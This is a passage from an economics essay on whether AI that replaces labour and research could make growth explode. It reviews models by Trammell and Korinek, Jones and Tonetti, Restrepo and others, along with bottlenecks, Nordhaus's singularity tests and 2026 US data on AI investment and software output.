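In both models the trend, b or g, can drift over time. The models differ in whether the next improvement tends to be larger because productivity is already higher.

Telling the models apart takes time. If productivity starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year, the exponential path is only 0.02 above the additive one after ten years. That gap is twice the typical measurement error if the error is 1%. In practice, telling them apart takes much longer than ten years because the trend itself is uncertain.

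Jones and colleagues use United States data from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942–1946. At each date, they estimate the current trend from the data available by then, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a trend from noise as new figures arrive. They then simulate forecasts from both models and compare the probabilities each assigned to the actual productivity level ten years later. The model that assigned the higher probability gains credibility.

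The comparison starts with a 90% probability that the exponential model is better than the additive one. New evidence gets only a quarter of its usual weight, since neither model is likely to be exactly right. The evidence is inconclusive until about 1960, and the additive model's probability stays near its initial 10% until the 1970s, then rises to almost 100%. On this account, Solow had no good reason to reject exponential growth in his 1957 study of productivity, which used data for 1909–1949.

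The additive model fits post-war productivity better than the exponential model. If productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year and reached 1.9 in 1983. Adding another 0.9 over the next 36 years gives 2.8 in 2019, while multiplying by 1.9 again gives 3.6. Actual productivity followed the additive projection. The additive model also explains the slowdown in percentage growth that economists have long treated as a puzzle, because a constant annual increase of 0.025 is 2.5% of 1 but only 0.9% of 2.8.

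The result also appears in other countries. In 23 mostly rich countries with data from 1950 to 2022, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors are typically 30% to 60% larger than the gradualist model's. Ireland is the main exception, and multinational companies distort its output figures. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan also rose along nearly straight lines, even during their economic miracles. China's record is ambiguous because its trend changed sharply around 1980.

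Jones and colleagues also examine forecasts by the US Council of Economic Advisers and by the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked for ten-year forecasts since 1992. Most of these forecasts are closer to the additive model than to the exponential one, apart from the Council's optimistic forecasts of 2017–2021. Forecasters may be lowering their expectations after each disappointing decade, so the match does not show that they believe in additive growth. More tellingly, the additive model was closer to the outcome than the professional forecasts were, especially between 2010 and 2020.

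Jones and colleagues first estimated the size of the shocks from the full record, which no forecaster could have had. The additive model still performed better when they estimated the shocks from only earlier data, and again when they allowed the trend to jump at unknown dates.

More importantly, the additive model did not predict the largest change in the record. With productivity in 1890 set to 1, the yearly increase was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. Both models' predictions for the 1950s were therefore too low. Jones and colleagues accept that the yearly increases get larger during industrial revolutions, so additive growth may describe the periods between major changes but be little help in predicting the next one. They also claim less than their title suggests. Their evidence is against strongly exponential growth, but a path that curves slightly upwards could fit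 as well as a straight line.

The finding also does not apply directly to world output. When productivity rises, firms invest more, so output per worker rises by a larger percentage than productivity. If capital's exponent is one third, growth in output per worker is about 1.5 times productivity growth. In the post-war example, growth in output per worker would have fallen from 3.8% a year in 1947 to 1.3% in 2019. Poorer countries can also grow quickly by adopting existing technology. Additive productivity growth in individual countries is therefore compatible with the steady 3.4% growth of world output since 1970, but it makes that rate less likely to continue once more countries have caught up.

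### Formulas that outlived their mechanisms

The population forecast failed because families after 1960 no longer responded to getting richer by having more children, even though the world could still support more people.

This link had been broken in developed countries since about 1880, so von Foerster and his co-authors could in principle have seen the problem, but world totals concealed it. Gibbs recounts that in the 1950s and 1960s, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies were quickly reducing death rates in many countries where birth rates were still high. This raised population growth to its all-time peak and kept population ahead of the formula's curve. But death rates can fall by that much only once. The formula looked most accurate in decades when growth came largely from falling death rates, which it did not include, and the cause it assumed was disappearing.

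The same break probably explains much of Roodman's run of low observations. When more output no longer leads to more people, growth can settle at a steady rate, as world output growth has since about 1970. Other causes may have contributed, including the end of rapid post-war recovery in Europe and Japan, and we can't tell from growth figures alone how much each one mattered.

The case is less clear for Hanson's model. It has no variable for whatever drives the industrial mode, so when growth did not speed up after 2000, researchers had no specific causal link to check. Exponential forecasts of productivity have a similar weakness, because they assume that improvements grow in proportion to what researchers have already achieved, and the postwar record suggests that they do not.

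In all of these cases, the curve's close fit to past data gave no sign that it would later fail, but evidence about the mechanism was available before it did. World birth rates were falling by the late 1960s, a quarter of a century before population dropped below the 1960 curve, and population growth had fallen below the formula's rate by the late 1970s. The failure of the old curves therefore shows that another acceleration would need a working feedback from output to the inputs that produce it, whether through people or through machines that can do their work. It does not show that growth can never accelerate again.

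## Theory of growth when machines can replace labour

Some of the relations in earlier growth models would still hold if production were automated. Society could still turn output into machines, and machines would still wear out. Ideas would remain non-rival, so every machine could use an idea that any one of them discovered. New ideas would probably also keep getting harder to find, because the difficulty depends on which ideas are left rather than on who looks for them.

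Labour limits growth in Solow's model and the semi-endogenous models because higher output does not bring more workers or researchers. If machines can do their work, higher output can buy more machines to do it. Davidson finds that many models designed to explain steady growth predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour closely enough. How fast the economy grows, and whether growth keeps accelerating, depends on which tasks machines take over.

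### Machines that build machines

Suppose machines can do every task in production. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in September 2025, then write output as the sum of what machines produce and what people produce. As machines accumulate, the human part becomes negligible, and

Y = A × K

K is the stock of machines, and A is the output of one unit of capital in a year. If society invests a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year,

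growth of K = s × A − d

When machines can replace labour, doubling their number doubles output and investment, whereas in Solow's model, with a capital share of one third, it raises them by only 26%. Ignoring wear, capital grows at the rate sA, where s is the share of output invested and A is output per unit of capital. With fixed technology this rate is constant, so growth is exponential.

Whether growth would be faster than today depends on A. Suppose, roughly as today, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, society invests 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. A is then 0.4, and capital grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. A fully automated economy with the same output per machine would therefore grow no faster than the present one. If a machine produced its own value every year (A = 1), growth would be 15%, and if it produced twice its value, 35%. Trammell and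 Korinek expect a dramatic acceleration unless A is very low or people save almost nothing. That seems plausible for machines that need no workers, but the equation does not determine A.

Technology may also keep improving for reasons outside the model. If A rises by 1% a year, so does the growth rate sA, and a growth rate of 20% becomes 54% after a century. Economists call this double-exponential growth, which accelerates forever but never reaches a singularity. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about savers, people would not cut their saving fast enough to stop this acceleration.

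Consumption could grow much more slowly than the stock of machines. Suppose machines can build other machines unaided, but consumer goods still need workers, and capital has an exponent of one third in the production function for those goods. Consumption then grows one third as fast as capital, so if the number of machines grows by 15% a year, consumption grows by 5%.

Machines need not be cheap for this regime to begin. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper from 2001, expects computers to complement people at first, which raises wages, and later to take over most jobs. Trammell and Korinek build on this idea with a model in which firms can spend on ordinary equipment or on robots that do a worker's job. Robots become worth building once

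capital per worker > cost of a robot equal to one worker × α / (1−α)

where α is the exponent on equipment. With α = 1/3 and a robot that costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. If capital per worker starts at $250,000 and grows by 2% a year, firms begin to build robots after 35 years, even if robots never get cheaper. Rapid progress in AI would bring the date forward, but in this model full automation needs only a machine that can do all human work at some finite cost.

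### Machines that also do research

When machines do research as well, technology depends on how many machines there are. The equation for ideas was dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ, where R is research effort. Let λ = 1, ignore wear, and suppose that society spends a fixed share r of output on research by machines. Then

dK/dt = s × A × K

dA/dt = θ × r × A × K × A^φ

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

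dA/dK = (θ × r / s) × A^φ

Integrating this shows that A^(1−φ) becomes proportional to K, so A is proportional to K^(1/(1−φ)). Capital grows at the rate sA, which gives

growth of K ∝ K^B, with B = λ/(1−φ)

for λ = 1. The ratio λ/(1−φ) also appeared in the semi-endogenous model, where multiplying it by population growth gave long-run growth per person. Here the same ratio makes growth accelerate, because output now produces the researchers.

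If φ = −2.1, which is close to estimates from US research productivity, B is 1/3.1, or about 0.32. A then rises as K^0.32, and output, which is A × K, rises as K^1.32. The scale effect on output is therefore 0.32/1.32, or 0.24, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 18%. Roodman's estimate of this effect for the historical record was 0.55, which implies a 46% increase per doubling.

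The table starts each economy with capital growing by 20% a year. It shows output relative to the start, with output growth in brackets.

| Years | Fixed technology | Technology improves 1% a year | Machines do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (20%) | 1 (21%) | 1 (26%) |
| 5 | 2.7 (20%) | 2.9 (22%) | 4.9 (39%) |
| 10 | 7.4 (20%) | 9.1 (23%) | 70 (75%) |
| 15 | 20 (20%) | 30 (24%) | 1.3 million (820%) |

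In the last column, output becomes infinite after 15.5 years. That column assumes that research has already caught up with the number of machines, so technology improves by 6.5% a year from the start. If that rate started at 1%, the singularity would come after about 23 years.

Most of the early speed comes from the high starting growth rate, not the feedback. With a scale effect of 0.24 and initial output growth of 3%, output would take 123 years to reach explosive growth and 137 years to become infinite. An economy of machines could therefore have a weaker scale effect than the historical one and still grow far faster, as long as each machine produces enough.

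A lower φ reduces the exponent on capital, from 0.5 at φ = −1 to 0.25 at φ = −3, and so slows the acceleration of growth. Trammell and Korinek note that growth is still hyperbolic for any such value of φ once machines can do all the work in production. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore supports a slower acceleration in this case, but cannot rule one out.

### Whether output pays for the machines

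Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from similar assumptions and finds no explosion. In his model, computing power can eventually do all the work essential to growth, including scientific work. Output then grows at the rate

growth of computing power × (1 + 1/(1−φ))

With φ = −2.1 and computing power growing by 20% a year, output grows by 26% a year, which is also the first figure in the last column of the table. The growth rate stays at 26% forever in Restrepo's economy but reaches 75% within ten years in the table.

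The difference comes from Restrepo's assumption that computing power grows at a constant rate set outside the model, so higher output doesn't increase it. He correctly writes that an explosion would require an exploding amount of computing power, but his model cannot show whether a richer economy would build that much. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) urge economists to explain the growth of computing power within the model.

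They also give reasons why it might slow down. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips that do many calculations in parallel have kept improving for longer, though Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of this slowdown. By their figures, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware.

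Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of the world's Nvidia chips, the main type used for AI, has doubled about every ten months for six years. Part of that growth comes from higher spending, which cannot outgrow the economy for long. Information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US output, so if chips stopped improving, spending could double between five and six times before it equalled all US output. At one doubling every ten months, that would take less than five years. After that, computing power could grow only through higher output or better chips, and its growth rate would depend on the feedback from output to machines.

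### Automating research but not production

AI systems might replace researchers long before they replace builders and nurses. If production still needs people, capital rises roughly in proportion to technology times the workforce. Automated research then leads to accelerating growth only if λ/(1−φ) is above 1. Trammell and Korinek take a value of about one third from Bloom and colleagues, which is far too low for growth to accelerate. At that value, automating research would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if population grows by 1% a year.

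The short run could be very different. Trammell and Korinek calculate, using one estimate of the brain's computing power, that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. With such software, research effort could multiply for years before a shortage of people to build chips slowed its growth. That might be long enough to invent machines that can do the remaining work in production.

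Partial automation of both research and production can also produce a singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), who treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old, derive such a case. In the version that Trammell and Korinek give, capital has the exponent α in production and ξ in research, and growth is hyperbolic if

(1−α) × (1−φ) < ξ

This is the same condition as in the simplified version of Roodman's model, with machines in place of people. If machines do all research (ξ = 1) and φ = −2.1, growth accelerates once α exceeds 0.68, about twice its usual value of one third. Growth could therefore begin to accelerate while people still do about a third of production. If machines do only half of research, α must exceed 0.84. However, the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough machines can always make up for a shortage of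 people.

Research on AI may have better returns than research in general. Trammell and Korinek report values of λ/(1−φ) of about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for software. These estimates leave out any help that chip and software research received from other fields, so they are probably too high. Better software lets the same chips run more virtual researchers, who improve the software further. With λ = 1 and a constant number of chips, efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to its own level to the power φ. If efficiency doubles in the first year and φ = 0.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after a little under eight years. If φ = −0.25, the growth rate instead falls by 16% with each doubling. The ratio λ/(1−φ) is 1.25 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so a modest error in measuring returns to research would reverse the forecast.

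Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating AI progress, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for greater chip production alone. These are judgements about AI progress, which need not bring equally fast growth in gross world product.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect these feedback loops to the rest of the economy. Discoveries in one sector help research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so several loops that are each too weak alone can produce an explosion together. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and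 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. This estimate depends on AI trends continuing and should not be treated as a forecast of world output.

Trammell and Korinek describe the GATE model, by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, as another attempt to quantify how AI could speed up its own development. Its results suggest that machines could do nearly all research within several years, and that rapid economic growth would follow. Trammell and Korinek consider parts of the calibration speculative.

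### Tasks that machines cannot do

All these accelerations weaken or fail if people remain essential to some tasks and those tasks are hard to replace. Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output then follows a simple rule:

1/Y = average of 1/(output of each task)

One very low task output keeps the average high, and therefore keeps Y low, however large the others are.

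At first, L workers spread evenly over all the tasks, and Y = L. Machines then take over a share f of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantity, so these tasks add nothing to the average. All workers move to the remaining share 1−f, where each task now gets L/(1−f) workers. This gives

1/Y = (1−f) × (1−f)/L

Y = L/(1−f)²

Output rises to four times its original level if machines do half of the tasks and to 100 times if they do nine tenths. If the displaced workers cannot move to other tasks, output rises only by a factor of 1/(1−f), where f is the share of tasks automated. The table also gives results for an elasticity of 0.3.

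| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3/4 | 16 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 9/10 | 100 | 10 | 27 |
| 99/100 | 10,000 | 100 | 720 |

These limits apply to the level of output, so growth could still be explosive as output approaches them. An economy that grows by 30% a year takes about 5 years to grow fourfold and 18 years to grow 100-fold. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list three drivers of faster growth: a surge of this kind from automating many tasks within a short period, the increasing returns that come from a workforce of AI systems, and the speed at which that workforce could expand.

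Aghion, Jones and Jones also use this approach to explain steady growth, as Trammell and Korinek recount. In one example, capital is plentiful, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and output grows by about 2% a year. The share of tasks done by people halves every 69 years, and each halving quadruples output. Past automation may therefore partly explain why growth has been steady. Growth would speed up if automation did, and would become explosive if machines took over around 15% of the remaining tasks a year.

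Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American data to estimate how fast this might happen. They call tasks that limit output "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. In their estimates, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines in private business had been limited to the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity from then to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks, because when machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the weak links soon limit output.

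Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what they measured, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and humans improve in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They also estimate the immediate effect of doing some tasks in unlimited quantity. Unlimited amounts of all the work that software now performs would raise US output by about 1%. Unlimited amounts of cognitive work that earns a third of national income would raise it by less than 20%. Both estimates assume that displaced workers do not move into the remaining jobs. If half of all labour income goes to cognitive work, and those workers could all move to the other human tasks and be equally productive there, the gain from unlimited cognitive work would be about 48%, which is still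 far from explosive growth.

In the simulations, ideas improve machines, and machines take over tasks in both production and research. The table shows income per person when the human share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
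| Long run | 19% a year | infinite before 2060 |

In the private-business version, income in 2060 is only 13% above the old trend. Its path is nearly the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever, although growth becomes infinite in the first case and falls towards 0.5% in the second. A reader therefore could not tell from this century's growth figures which case applied.

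The long-run figure of 19% is very fragile. It depends on a single measure of total feedback, which is 0.95 in this version. If F is this measure and n is population growth, long-run growth is

F × n / (1−F)

With n = 1%, an F of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19%. Changing φ from −2, the value Jones and Tonetti use, to −2.1 lowers F to 0.92 and long-run growth to 11%. Any F above 1 gives a singularity. The result that growth stays slow over the next few decades is more robust, provided weak links limit output as much as an elasticity of 0.3 implies and machines improve at their historical pace.

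Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a blog post from July 2026, disputes the pace of growth that Jones and Tonetti project. It quotes 13% as the growth rate in 2040 in their fastest case, presumably from a later draft than the March version, which gives 9.6%. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040 as a result. Both sides agree that growth can explode once the weak links are gone. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation moves through the tasks fast enough.

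Some human tasks may not be weak links. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not expand for the economy to grow. If people kept only supplementary work, output could still grow without limit. Thompson and colleagues add that machines would then need to master only enough human tasks to sustain growth, not all of them. They point out that sport depends on human struggle and would lose its value if machines played it. But they warn that people spend more on services such as health care and education as they get richer, so the human share of spending might not shrink as Restrepo expects.

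New kinds of work are a weaker obstacle. Trammell and Korinek accept that technology has always created new tasks for people, and that counting only today's tasks makes full automation look closer than it is. But people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities. Once machines have all of these abilities, they can do any new task a person could.

### Land, energy and materials

A fixed supply of land or minerals can slow growth even when machines do all the work. Suppose natural resources have a share of 5% in production and an elasticity of substitution of 1 with everything else. If technology improves at a fixed rate g, output grows in the long run at

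g / (share of natural resources)

which is 20% a year for g = 1%. Before automation, when capital's share is one third, the same technology gives 1.5% growth per person. Resources thus turn double-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth, though at a very high rate. If their share were 10%, the rate would be 10%.

When machines also do research, a resource share of 5% is too small to stop the acceleration. With φ = −2.1, the left-hand side of the earlier condition is 0.05 × 3.1, or about 0.16, so growth is hyperbolic if capital's exponent in research is above 0.16. Trammell and Korinek report that the resource share is below 5% and not clearly rising.

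The elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs matters more than resources' present share of income. If resources are hard to replace, their share rises as machines multiply, and output eventually grows only as fast as people or machines find ways to use resources better. Trammell and Korinek expect such limits to be far off. The world uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations, so more energy would make more of them available. Studies find that energy becomes easier to replace over longer periods. Thompson and colleagues are less confident that machines can substitute for materials and space as well as for labour.

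If energy use rose in step with output at 20% a year, it would grow by a factor of 5,000 and equal all of that sunlight in less than fifty years. An explosive economy would therefore have to use energy far more efficiently, or find other sources, within decades. Energy limits are a good reason to doubt the infinite output in the formulas, but they give little reason to doubt a few decades of fast growth unless power plants and mines take too long to build.

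### Experiments, profits and regulation

Adding researchers may not speed up some kinds of research. If each improvement needs a two-year trial, builds on the result of the last one and raises productivity by at most 10%, technology cannot improve by more than about 5% a year. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which growth approaches such a ceiling. In these models, automating research brings growth closer to the ceiling but does not raise the ceiling. But they argue that large AI systems may divide up research better than separate human brains can, and that better technology might shorten the experiments. No one has measured how much these effects could speed up research.

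Machines may also need information that only economic activity produces. Workers learn much of what they know by doing their jobs, while AI systems have so far learned largely from text on the internet. If further progress requires data from factories and hospitals, even a million virtual researchers would have to wait for the economy to produce it. Growth could continue to accelerate, but it would be limited by the economy's output rather than by computing power.

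The incentive to invent could also weaken. A company that invests in a better product earns profits only until someone else improves on it, so if improvements arrive too quickly, companies cannot recover their costs. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which automating one stage of research slows growth, because it shortens the period of profit that pays for the other stage. This limit comes from the way markets reward research, so governments could in principle loosen it by paying for research directly.

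Even where machines can do a task, people may remain cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It estimated that human labour would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved each year. The study covers only one technology, but it shows why machines may be able to do all work well before they actually do it.

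Regulation would act like a weak link. If the law reserved a tenth of all tasks for people, and the elasticity between tasks were 0.5, output could rise at most 100-fold. Rules that slow the building of data centres or power plants would lower the rate at which output turns into machines. Such rules would have to cover most of the world to hold back world growth for long. If a country that produces 1% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, its output would match that of all other countries combined within twenty years.

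Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. They conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times faster than today's, and that such growth is plausible if AI can replace labour broadly. They also think high confidence is unwarranted, because no one knows how strictly governments will respond or how quickly land, energy and capital can expand. This seems fair, but even if no single objection is decisive, a few moderate delays in research, construction and permits could together make the acceleration much slower.

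### What carries over from the historical models

The gradualist mechanism still applies if machines count as economic actors, since they would copy one another's discoveries and produce more of their own kind, as growing human populations once did. But Roodman's constants were fitted to an economy in which people did the research and depended on land for food. In the example above, the scale effect on output falls from his 0.55 to 0.24, while the starting growth rate rises several-fold. Extending his curve would therefore get both numbers wrong, and it could match the example's explosion date only by coincidence.

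Hanson's sequence of foraging, farming and industry is only an analogy for growth under automated production. An economy of self-building machines with fixed technology would look like a new growth mode, with a constant and much higher growth rate. But that rate would depend on how much each machine produces and how much society invests, and neither can be inferred from the speed-ups of earlier modes. For output to double every two weeks, capital would have to grow at a continuous rate of about 1,800% a year. Even if society invested half its output, each unit of capital would have to produce 36 times its own value every year. Whether machines could produce that much is an engineering question.

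Extrapolating today's growth rate makes sense only if people remain a bottleneck, and even then the rate could change. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, growth can stay near 2% for a long time. If automation stops at tasks that only people can do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

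## What the economy and forecasters show so far about automation and growth

If machines are starting to replace labour on a large scale, economic statistics should eventually show it, but which figures change first depends on the model. In Hanson's account of growth modes, a small sector doubles quickly for years while total growth hardly changes. In the gradualist model, growth rises slowly across the whole economy. If capital can replace workers closely, output per hour should grow faster, and more of national income should go to the owners of capital. If people remain essential to some tasks, growth may stay near its old rate even as machines take over many other tasks.

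The table compares three scenarios for world growth, all starting from the 3.1% that the International Monetary Fund expects for 2026. In the first, AI spreads slowly and adds 0.06 percentage points to growth every year. In the second, growth follows the gradualist equation with Roodman's preferred B of 0.55. In the third, an automated sector that starts at 0.1% of world output doubles every year while everything else grows at 3%.

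| Years from now | Slow spread | Smooth acceleration | New growth mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 12% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 45% |

Slow spread and smooth acceleration give the same figures for ten years, although growth eventually levels off under slow spread and explodes under smooth acceleration. The new mode stands out sooner, but annual world growth has been as high as 7.3% since 1950, so even 5.6% growth could just reflect an ordinary good year. Data on the fast-growing sector itself would give an earlier warning, but also many false alarms, because most such sectors slow down before they affect growth in the whole economy.

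### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested whether the economy was nearing a "singularity", a boundary beyond which progress in computing makes economic growth rise sharply. Whether the economy crosses it depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs. If the price of computing halves relative to everything else and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, relative spending on computing falls by 29%, so the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up a shrinking share of spending as prices keep falling. With an elasticity of 2, relative spending doubles, and computing gradually comes to account for most spending.

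One of Nordhaus's tests is whether consumers shift their spending towards information as it gets cheaper. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the other six, which concern production. As the singularity approaches, productivity growth should speed up, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should approach 100%, capital should get cheaper and accumulate faster, information technology should make up more of it, and wages should grow faster. Only two of the seven trends pointed towards a singularity, and at their pace then, both would have taken about a century or more to reach it. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

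Tests of this kind are better at detecting a gradual approach than a new growth mode. Two years into the third future in the table, world growth is still only 3.4%, which would look almost normal to an analyst extending past trends. The tests seem to have last appeared in Nordhaus's 2021 journal article, before the present boom in AI investment. However, official US figures allow a rough update of the two most important tests.

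U.S. productivity growth has recovered from its slowdown, but only to about its long-run average. Output per hour outside farming grew 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and has grown 2.3% a year since, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI explains much of the recovery. They attribute it mostly to causes that came before generative AI, though they finished most of their analysis in June.

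Productivity grew much faster in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Single quarters are unreliable, though, and the bureau's first estimate for this one was 3.6%. Hours worked have risen by only 0.2% in a year, while output has risen by 2.6%. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would a workforce that has stopped growing for other reasons.

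The test of income shares gives a clearer result. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47.3% is a broad measure of capital's share that includes rent, interest and wear on machines as well as profits, and it is still far from 100%. Even if workers had received all output in 1947, their share would have fallen by only 0.6 percentage points a year since then, and at that pace it would reach zero in about 2115. It would have to fall much faster for a singularity to occur this century.

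The largest changes were in non-financial corporations, where output per hour rose by 5.0% in a year and profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%. But these corporations produce more than half of all non-farm business output, so the 5.0% is consistent with the 2.4% for non-farm business as a whole only if productivity fell in the rest of the sector. Part of the 5.0% is therefore probably measurement error. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1%, so there is no sign yet of factories that run with far fewer people.

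### Spending on AI and output from AI

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1% (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Quarterly growth varies widely. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

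AI investment is growing far faster than the economy. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first official estimate for that quarter, fast enough to double in a little over two years. Computing power has grown faster still because chips also improve, and the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months. The AI sector resembles the small, fast-growing sector that would come before a new growth mode, but much of its money comes from investors who expect future profits, so it does not yet pay for its own growth.

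Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates how much spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has added to US output. This spending is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, an increase of 1.3% of GDP over the 2015–2022 trend. Furman assumes that three quarters of the increase went on imports, which do not count towards US output. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, the buildout has made GDP only 0.3% higher than it would have been, which adds a little over 0.1 percentage points to annual growth since the surge began in mid-2024. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the gain in GDP to 0.6%.

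The national accounts support his point about imports. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a much higher estimate by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. It is hard to see how the estimate could be that high unless it leaves out most of the imports.

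The imports do count toward world output, because another country produced them. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, so an extra 1.3% of US GDP is about 0.3% of the world's, or roughly 0.15 percentage points of world growth a year since mid-2024. Some of the gain goes to Asia. *AI如何拉动中国经济？* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, estimates that AI is adding 0.3 to 0.5 points to China's growth.

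The AI boom may also be displacing other investment. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, a drop about half as large as the increase in AI spending. Over the past year, construction spending fell by 22% for factories and rose by 6% for power. For machines to multiply faster, society has to invest a larger share of its output, and these figures suggest that the total share has risen by less than AI spending has. High interest rates explain some of the fall in other investment, and Furman says the boom has helped to push them up.

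Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI systems inside it ever do useful work. Whether growth accelerates depends on what those systems produce, and there is much less evidence of that. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on economy-wide productivity is small so far. Furman believes a small gain from AI has begun to appear, but calls the signs debatable.

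### More code, but few more releases

Software development is a good place to look for AI's effect on output, because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records of their work. The best early evidence comes from three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which gave randomly chosen developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combine the results for 4,867 developers and find that the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error is 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

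Newer AI tools can write and change whole programs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. The number of recorded changes to code rose by 40% with tools that complete lines, 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

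Far less of this reached users. Projects rose by 50% and software releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports that releases rose by 20% and lines of code by 741%. According to the paper's abstract, four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Users have limited time, so total use might not rise much even if the apps improved.

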